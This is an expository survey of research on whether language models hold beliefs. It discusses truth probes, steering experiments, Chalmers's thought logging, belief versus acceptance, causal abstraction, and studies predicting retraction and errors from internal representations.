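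Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an imagined model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Suppose researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment was a narrower test, because the model only had to label statements TRUE or FALSE.

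The effects of a belief are hard to predict without knowing the model's goals. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two will write different things. Models also use many states that aren't beliefs about a claim's truth, such as representations of grammar.

Together, the conditions rule out many alternatives to belief, but perhaps not all. A reading that meets them might instead track expert opinion, which is accurate on settled facts, coherent when averaged, available on many topics and useful for predicting textbooks. To tell the two apart, researchers would need claims on which the model has good evidence that the experts are wrong.

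### Testing all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four conditions with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In an attention step, several heads work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. A probe on one head therefore reads only that head's output instead of the sum of everything computed so far.

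The probes were highly accurate in large models, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, and found it was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

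The moderate coherence is the main reason for caution, since Levinstein and Herrmann originally objected to truth probes because the probes' readings failed under negation. The uniformity result is ambiguous in the same way as Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe, because a direction fitted to many domains may be a sum of domain-specific directions. Steering may also have changed the models' behaviour only by making certain words more likely.

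### Logging a model's attitudes

A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing, wanting or supposing that it is raining. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to read these attitudes, not just concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may represent killing humans or not killing them. Even knowing the full proposition isn't enough to identify the attitude. A model that represents members of some group being denied loans may believe that this happens, or may have it as a goal.

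Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a system that records a model's attitudes as they change. In a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log could be infinitely long, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could instead include only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most important ones. Later versions might add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

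A truth probe supplies only a small part of such a log. Researchers must choose the claims beforehand and know which training examples are true. The score may not show whether the model judges a claim to be true or merely supposes it. A reading also reflects only what is active in the model at the time. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and Chalmers suggests a network would store such standing beliefs in its weights.

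Chalmers sees some progress in a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues. They used one probe to find names in a text, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each one. The method only covers relations the researchers chose in advance.

Chalmers argues that researchers can study generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. This is his reply to critics who object that language models have no minds and therefore no attitudes. In the generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. He also rejects the objection that a description of the algorithm would be enough, because such a description may predict behaviour better but can miss the reasons for that behaviour.

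### Can two different logs fit the same model?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique log of a system's attitudes to recover. If attitudes are whatever makes the best sense of the system's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well. The argument goes back to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson.

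For example, suppose an agent tests its code before delivering it whenever

p × h > c

where p is its degree of belief that the code has a bug, h is how bad it considers a bug to be, and c is the cost of testing. With p = 0.1 and h = 100, the product is 10. With p = 0.5 and h = 20, it is also 10, so the agent makes the same choice at every cost. One log would describe an agent that trusts its code but dreads bugs, and the other an agent that expects a bug half the time but minds less.

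With more evidence, researchers might be able to decide between the two logs. The agent could forecast how often its code will fail, although its forecasts might not be sincere. A probe could also help if researchers knew that it measured degree of belief, but they would first have to rule out other interpretations of its score.

The abstract concludes that one must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on attributing attitudes. Chalmers's project already lets the interpreter use the network's weights, activations and environment as well as its behaviour, whereas Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. This extra evidence should eliminate some of the competing logs, though perhaps not all.

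The remaining ambiguity matters more if the competing logs lead to different predictions about what the model would do. If their predictions matched in every possible situation, the logs might differ only in the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If their predictions match only in the situations tested so far, the ambiguity is a more practical problem, but further tests can distinguish the logs.

### Representations without stable behaviour

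Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, partly defend applying folk psychology to language models. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that models' internal states meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation: the states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, in this case training.

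Sceptics argue that models only memorise text or learn to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. They cite a version of the Othello experiment as evidence against memorisation. Its training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on the omitted games.

But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have such dispositions. Coding agents break a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and intentions. But users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' apparent goals may be a patchwork of influences from training and prompts.

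They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varying answers, so a model may give different answers without changing its beliefs.

The second reply implies that belief readings should stay the same when only the answers change, which probes can test. In Lampinen and colleagues' role-plays, the readings changed along with the answers, which counts against this reply for those conversations. The role-plays are also a problem for the first reply. Readings sometimes switched with the speaker within one session, so each role, not just each session, would have to count as a separate agent.

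### Using a representation and forming a new one

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that a system can have a meaningful representation and use it, then asks what else follows. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give the same answer to every question about the map, including new ones. Both then receive reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different environment. One system draws a new map while the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no questions about the old map could have revealed.

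Wu concludes that evidence about how a system applies a representation can justify claims about untested applications, but doesn't by itself show that the system can form new representations. For example, the interventions on Othello-GPT show that it uses a representation of the board, but not that it could work out the rules of another game from examples.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. A deployed model's weights don't change, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from what it reads during a conversation. Accurate readings on a fixed list of statements don't test this ability, so if Helton is right, they aren't enough to show that a state is a belief, even if steering shows that the model uses it.

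Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a condition about how beliefs change over time. They mention the standard Bayesian rule, which would provide a test. After learning E, one's confidence in A should become

P₁(A) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E)

where P₀ is confidence before learning E and P₁ is confidence afterwards. If a probe gives "A and E" a reading of 0.3 and E a reading of 0.4, its reading for A should be 0.75 once the model has learned that E is true. A model might fail this test without lacking beliefs, since people often fail to follow the rule as well. But readings that moved in the wrong direction, or not at all, would be hard to reconcile with belief.

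### Belief or acceptance?

Even a reading that responds to evidence might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. They use "acceptance" in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, where accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer planning a defence, for example, may accept that the client is innocent while privately doubting it.

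Acceptances guide behaviour, occur in many domains and have to be somewhat consistent with each other, so they can meet the conditions of use, uniformity and coherence. They can also meet the accuracy condition if most of the accepted claims are true. Unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, acceptances depend on what is at stake. Language models have many occasions for acceptance because they are often prompted to play a role or take something for granted.

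Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by observing a model's behaviour in many settings, varying its instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history. They compare this with research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce narrower signals. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

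Friedman and Duede's objection applies only to readings from a narrow range of contexts. Researchers could take readings while varying the evidence and the stakes, although Friedman and Duede consider designing such a dataset a research task in itself. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and a probe indicates that the agent takes the backup to be complete. The next table gives the expected readings for belief, acceptance and fragmented belief, in which different contexts bring out different beliefs.

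| Change | Single belief | Acceptance | Fragmented belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log shows that the backup failed | Reading falls | Reading may stay high if the task still requires the assumption | Reading falls here, but perhaps not in other contexts |
| Losing the files becomes much more costly | Reading stays the same | Reading may fall | Reading stays the same |
| The agent gets a different task but no new evidence | Reading stays the same | Reading may change | Reading may change |
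| One prompt combines both tasks | Reading stays the same | Reading may still depend on the task | Conflicting readings should converge |

A probe could be more informative than behaviour when the stakes rise. A sensible agent would check the backup again before deleting irreplaceable files, even if it was as confident as before. It would do so whether it believed or merely accepted that the backup was complete. A good belief reading would stay the same if the agent believed this, but might fall if the agent merely accepted it.

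### Does variation across contexts count against belief?

People's beliefs can also depend on context. Someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may know how to spell "dreamt". On fragmentation views, such as the one Friedman and Duede cite from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, people don't have one body of beliefs available for every purpose. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' model used a false law of gravity to solve problems but identified it as false when looking for errors.

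Variation alone therefore doesn't rule out belief. Chalmers takes a similar view of unreliable answers. In his view, consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false belief, while a model whose answer depends on the prompt may be in a state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which people have no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context.

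Fragmentation can explain any result if there is no limit on the number of fragments. Suppose researchers record whether a model takes a claim to be true in ten contexts that provide no new evidence about it, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A single stable belief allows only two of them, true in every context or false in every context. Two fragments allow four, if the researchers decide beforehand which contexts belong to which fragment. Ten fragments, one for each context, allow all 1,024, so no result could count against that hypothesis.

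Fragmented belief is a useful explanation only if a few fragments cover many contexts and predict the readings in new contexts. For the false law of gravity, one could test whether the model still relies on the law when solving new kinds of problems and still rejects it when doing new kinds of error-checking.

Some variation fits neither belief nor acceptance. In one test by Schouten and colleagues, random characters moved a probe's readings about as much as a relevant premise did. Random characters provide no evidence, set no new task and don't change the stakes, so a reading that depends on them this much is a poor candidate for a belief. The problem may be in the probe rather than the model, since training the probe on different data reduced the effect.

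## Does saying what a model represents predict its behaviour best?

The evidence doesn't settle which kind of description best predicts a model's behaviour, because each kind succeeded in a separate experiment, against different alternatives. A probe for what a model takes to be true predicts whether the model will take back its own answer. A check on whether the model is using its usual mechanism predicts errors on unfamiliar inputs, mostly better than confidence scores and ordinary probes do. The probability a model gives each answer explains some results that look like readings of truth, although that probability may itself measure how strongly the model believes the answer.

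### One behaviour, three predictions

Suppose a user asks a model to name a politician born in New York City, and the model answers "Hillary Clinton". Clinton was born in Chicago, and the model says so when asked separately. Will it correct itself if it keeps writing? The table shows what each kind of description predicts, first in the original context and then in a new one, where someone adds "is" after the name so that the model can't stop there.

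| Description | Predicts a correction if | Effect of adding "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Content-level: the model takes its answer to be false | A belief probe gives the answer a low reading | None, because the belief is the same |
| Causal: information stored at the answer leads the model to go on and check it | The information is there and the model doesn't stop first | More corrections, because the model can't stop |
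| Structural: the answer has a low probability among the possible answers | That probability is low | None, because the probability is the same |

For the comparison to be fair, researchers have to fix each description before they test the new context. Otherwise, someone who favours content-level descriptions could always explain a surprising result by adding another belief or goal afterwards. Goals do belong in these descriptions, since a model could take its answer to be false and have a reason not to say so.

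The descriptions also have to be short. A causal description that listed every weight would predict perfectly, because using it would amount to running the model. The descriptions must also predict what the model does, whereas Ying and colleagues' Mahalanobis similarity, though a successful structural measure, predicts how well a probe transfers.

### What content could add

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are patterns that let us predict behaviour with less computation. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find where a glider will be after 400 steps on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, we could update all 40,000 cells 400 times, which takes 16 million updates, or we could just move the glider 100 cells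 diagonally. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something, but it is usually worth the risk. Similarly, we can use beliefs and desires to predict what people will do without tracking their neurons.

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's earlier claim that we can treat some computers as rational, whether or not they have thoughts, because this is the most efficient way to predict them. On this view, whether to describe a language model by its beliefs depends on how well doing so predicts its behaviour, including in new contexts.

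The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a related argument, which Yetman illustrates with a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. The squirrel's goal and its representation of where the feeder is explain every route, whereas a neural description would differ for each one. Shea also holds that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman disputes this second claim, because someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost even though the map is correct. Knowing what a state represents therefore does little to predict behaviour unless one also knows how the system uses that state.

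One can go further and argue that a state's causal role is all that matters for predicting behaviour. Yetman grants that information has no causal powers of its own, so any effect on behaviour must come from the state that carries it. If content also depends on a system's history, it may add nothing to predictions of the output. Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that the content of AI systems depends partly on factors outside them. They imagine a bank's neural network that gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. With other training data, the same initial program could have become a system for evaluating political affiliation. If two such histories happened to produce identical weights, both networks would output 550 for Lucie's data, and knowing what the number meant wouldn't help anyone predict it.

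Saying what the model represents would still help to predict whether the number is right and which errors further training would remove. It also matters for explaining the result. Even after the bank shows Lucie every calculation, she doesn't know which facts about her led to the refusal.

### Content as a place in a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, bring the two sides closer together by tying what a state represents to its place in a causal model. Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals, which is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces match, because the objects in each pair are the same. A simple circuit for this task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three further variables:

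B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

A neural network implements the circuit if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the circuit's variables such that

τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(circuit after the matching change)

where Run gives the values that result. If both pairs consist of identical objects, for example, switching the part of the network that corresponds to B₂ from 1 to 0 should change the answer from yes to no.

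B₂ then represents whether the second pair is the same if it carries this information, the system uses the information for the task, and B₂ can be wrong. If B₂ is 0 for two identical faces, the network misrepresents them, and we can predict the resulting wrong answer from the circuit. This puts Shea's explanation of failure in causal terms. The circuit also specifies how the system uses the state, which Yetman found missing.

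But the definition is very permissive. Consider a second circuit that gives the same answer as the first for every input. Its variable D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. A probe could read from either circuit whether the first pair is the same, although changing D₁ alone wouldn't affect the second circuit's answer. Yet with a complicated enough translation, the second circuit counts as implementing the first. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild conditions and with no limits on the translation, every network implements every algorithm for its task.

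Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal notion of implementation, but not as a guide to new contexts. Suppose arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A system that really works like the first circuit only has to set B₂ correctly for arrows, and the rest works as before. Whether it will depends on how it encodes B₂, so a useful translation has to fit the way the system itself works. Linear translations may be a reasonable first guess. If the system fails on arrows, B₂ represented sameness only for faces. Labelling B₂ "same" therefore lets us predict which new inputs will switch it on, which we couldn't do from the circuit alone.

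### When two networks have the same log

A list of a model's attitudes can hide differences that affect its later inferences. Suppose two networks both believe a meeting is on Monday. The first stores only this claim and works out "Monday or Tuesday" when someone asks. The second also stores "Monday or Tuesday" separately, having learned it from another source. A simple version of the thought log that Chalmers proposes would list the same two beliefs for both. If both networks then learn that the meeting isn't on Monday, the second can infer that it is on Tuesday, but the first has no reason to.

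Chalmers envisages later versions of the log that also record reasons and mechanisms. Such a log would distinguish the two networks, because it would record that the first network's "Monday or Tuesday" depends on "Monday". But it would then include causal information as well as content. Adding conditional beliefs, such as "if not Monday, then Tuesday", could distinguish the networks while keeping the log purely about content, but the log would need an entry for every piece of news a network might receive.

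### A belief reading that predicts retraction

The question about New York politicians comes from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025), which examines when models retract an answer without being asked to. Yang and Jia asked models to name a person with a given profession and birthplace, or a child of a celebrity's parent. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for example about the person's birthplace. Then they placed each answer in the model's reply and let the model continue.

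The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%. To find out why, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers from other question sets and read the activations just after each answer. The readings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, though they should have done this well if the models had internally treated their wrong answers as false. They predicted much better which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that a model acts on its momentary belief about an answer, which can differ from the knowledge it shows when asked separately.

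They then steered along the difference of means between right and wrong answers in the other question sets. The table shows how many wrong answers Llama retracted on the birthplace questions.

| Steering at the end of the answer | Model free to stop | "is" added after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 57.4% |
| Towards "false" | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Towards "true" | 0.7% | 32.1% |

Steering towards "false" also made the model retract about 87% of its right answers, as one would expect if it now represented all its answers as false. The direction also worked on the celebrity questions, and after Yang and Jia had fine-tuned the model to judge its answers. It even produced more retractions than a direction they built from the model's own retractions (92.7% against 73.2%), although few examples were available for that second direction. So a direction chosen for its content also affected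 retraction, which wasn't used to choose it.

But the right-hand column favours the causal description. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so adding "is" after the answer can't change the belief reading at the answer, yet it more than doubled the share of retractions. The model retracted more often with "is" added and steering towards "true" than with neither. With neither, it stopped right after 74% of its answers. On the celebrity questions, where it stopped after 60%, adding "is" made almost no difference, so stopping early isn't the whole explanation either.

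Yang and Jia also traced how steering takes effect. They copied only the attention value vectors at the answer's last token (the content that later tokens can pick up from it) from a steered run into an ordinary one. With "is" added, the model then retracted 97.8% of the time, about as often as with full steering. Copying how strongly the model attends to the answer gave only 59.4%. They did not test whether the value vectors predict retraction better than the probe does.

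The probe may also be measuring something other than a belief. In Tran's experiment, a correctness probe on Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to track which answer the model would keep, and that signal would also predict retraction. In a test on maths problems, Yang and Jia steered the model at the first mistake in 188 wrong solutions. Steering towards "false" led to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases, but steering towards "true" also did so in 17.6%, so disturbing the calculation may account for almost half of the effect.

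### Is the usual mechanism at work?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the causal approach by predicting when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They used five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect the answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes |
|---|---|---|
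| Indirect object identification | Work out which of two people receives something | Names in another language; new sentence templates |
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies in a range | Another currency format; typos |
| RAVEL | Recall a fact | Another language; different worked examples |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | New symbols for the options; distracting text |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction | Longer prompts; rephrased prompts |

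Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computes the variable that normally leads to the right answer. In the first task, this variable is whether the person to be named comes first or second in the sentence. Suppose that the model reads a new sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The answer is Mary, who comes first. Huang and colleagues take the part of the activation that encodes position and copy it into a run on another sentence, about Anna and Tom, that the model is known to handle correctly. If the copied part really encodes "first", the model should now answer "Anna". They repeat this with k such sentences and calculate

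score = (number of runs that give the expected answer) / k

Researchers first find the relevant part of the activation by searching for a linear subspace in which swapping values has the expected effect. A high score on a new sentence then suggests that the model is using its usual mechanism and will therefore be right.

The table compares the method's AUROC with that of two others in one changed context per task. Confidence is the average log-probability of the model's output, using whichever version did best. The probe reads the last token of the prompt.

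| Changed context | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, language of names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed contexts and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. The probe scored higher on unchanged prompts. On PriceTag, it scored 0.955 with the original prompts, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.627 with the new currency format.

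Part of this advantage could come from the extra runs and prior knowledge that the method needs. The study's correctness probes allow a more even comparison because they differ only in where they read from. Averaged over the ten changes, probes on the causal variables had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for probes on the last token and 0.68 for probes on the remaining part of the activation. The lead over the last token came mostly from the first and third tasks. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal-variable and last-token probes did almost equally well, probably because the mechanisms for those tasks are only partly known. For MMLU, researchers know little more than how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general, since the subjects range from law to algebra.

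Huang and colleagues also found that causal influence isn't enough for prediction. Some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but did not predict well whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them even when it goes on to make a mistake.

These results aren't evidence against descriptions of what a model represents in general. The successful variables were compared with confidence scores and correctness probes, which aren't designed to read what the model takes to be true. The successful variables also have content, such as which person comes first or whether a price is above the lower limit. According to Geiger and colleagues, checking that the model computes such a variable is a way of checking what it represents.

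### Answer mass

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many directions supposedly about correctness, safety or bias instead follow the model's own preferences among answers. They define the mass of an answer a to a question q as

m(a) = Σ P(y | q)

where the sum runs over every text y that gives this answer. Suppose that a model writes "12" with probability 0.20, "The answer is 12" with 0.15, "twelve" with 0.05 and "14" with 0.30. The most likely single text is "14", but the answer 12 has a mass of 0.40 and 14 only 0.30. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated mass from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

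They hypothesize that one direction in the model's activations at the end of an answer reflects that answer's probability mass relative to the alternatives. A second direction, at the end of the question, would reflect how concentrated the mass is across answers, measured by Σ m(a)², the chance that two separately generated answers agree. Given two new questions, probes trained to read this concentration identified the one with the higher value 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

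To separate mass from correctness, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of correctness probes, both with accurate labels. They trained one set on questions where the right answer had much more mass than a wrong one, and the other on questions where it had much less. They compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose wording has the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, the first set beat the baseline and the second fell below it.

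This shows that mass strongly influences correctness probes, but it doesn't show that the activations lack a separate direction for truth. The earlier example of a confounded probe illustrates this if the second number encodes the model's own preference instead of commonness. Training on right answers that the model doesn't prefer, (1, −2), and wrong ones that it does, (−1, 2), gives the direction (2, −4). On a question where the model prefers the right answer, that answer, (1, 2), scores 2 − 8 = −6 and the wrong one, (−1, −2), scores −2 + 8 = 6. The probe scores the wrong answer higher even though the first number encodes correctness perfectly.

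The reversal was also absent in one setting, where Qwen 2.5 3B solved maths problems step by step. A probe trained on the conflicting cases still picked a correct solution for 70.7% of problems, compared with 78.7% for the other probe.

In a second experiment, probes were trained only to distinguish the wrong answer with the most probability mass from the wrong answer with the least, so their training data included no right answers. These are their accuracies on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, where guessing gives 25%.

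| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

A probe can pick out right answers without having learned any contrast between right and wrong. But the baseline is weak, because a right answer can have unusual wording. A more relevant comparison is with choosing the option to which the model gives the most probability mass. The probes learned to imitate that ranking, so their lead over the baseline doesn't show that they contain more information than the model's output. On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, they beat the baseline by only 5 to 15 points.

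Yu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with the average difference between right and wrong answers. The vector shifted the model further towards whichever answer already had more probability, whereas a direction for truth should always shift it towards the right one. Any intervention that widens the existing gap between the answers' scores would give the same result. For example, multiplying all scores by 1.1 turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 2.2, whichever answer is ahead. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to this vector.

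### A rival to belief or a measure of it?

When a question has one right answer and the model has no reason to lie, answer mass is a natural measure of degree of belief, so a model that gives 80% of its mass to one option can reasonably count as 80% confident in it. A probe that reads belief should therefore produce the results Yu and colleagues found. Where a wrong answer has far more mass, the model probably believes it, so the correctness labels are the reverse of the model's beliefs, and a probe trained on them should give higher scores to answers the model disbelieves. Wrong answers also differ in how plausible the model finds them, so a probe can learn degrees of belief from wrong answers alone. These experiments are evidence against the probes reading truth, but they leave open whether the probes read mass or belief.

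In other cases, how likely a model is to give an answer differs from how confidently it represents that answer as true. If someone asks for a prime number, a model may answer "7" far more often than "101", although it represents both as prime with equal confidence. An instruction to answer falsely makes a false answer more likely without changing what the model represents as true.

| Situation | Belief | Answer mass |
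|---|---|---|
| Exam question with one right answer | High for the preferred answer | High for the preferred answer |
| "Name a prime number": 7 or 101 | High for both | Much higher for 7 |
| Instruction to answer falsely | Still high for the true answer | High for a false answer |

Two earlier results suggest that some probes measure more than the probability mass a model gives an answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked a right answer first although its mass was close to zero, but the probe may have detected what right answers tend to look like. Yang and Jia generated five answers to each question and used the share that agreed with a given answer to predict whether the model would retract it. This gave an AUROC of only 0.533, far below the belief probe's.

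That second test is weaker than it looks because five answers measure mass only in steps of 0.2, and many of the questions have several right answers, as the prime-number question does, so a low mass needn't mean low confidence. P(True) would be a better competitor. Like mass, it depends only on the output, but it concerns one answer at a time.

### Comparisons that are still missing

| Study | Behaviour | Content-level | Causal | Structural |
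|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Jia | Retracting an answer | Belief probe | Traced, but not used for prediction | Uncertainty, partly from five answers per question |
| Huang and colleagues | Answering correctly after a change of prompt | Correctness probes only | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence in the output |
| Yu and colleagues | Choosing among answers | Correctness probes only | None | Answer mass |

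No column has the same method in all three rows, so the margins can't be compared across studies. The methods also have different requirements. Counterfactual simulation requires a known mechanism and many extra runs, a belief probe requires labelled statements, and mass requires a list of options or many generated answers.

PriceTag could be used to test directly whether content or causal role predicts behaviour better. One could train a belief probe on unrelated facts, apply it to the claim that the price is above the lower limit, and check whether its reading predicts errors in a new currency as well as counterfactual simulation does. For retraction, the belief reading still needs to be compared with P(True), a better estimate of mass, and the value vectors that carry the effect of steering. Testing these three with and without the added "is" would show which can predict a change in behaviour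 that the belief reading at the answer can't.
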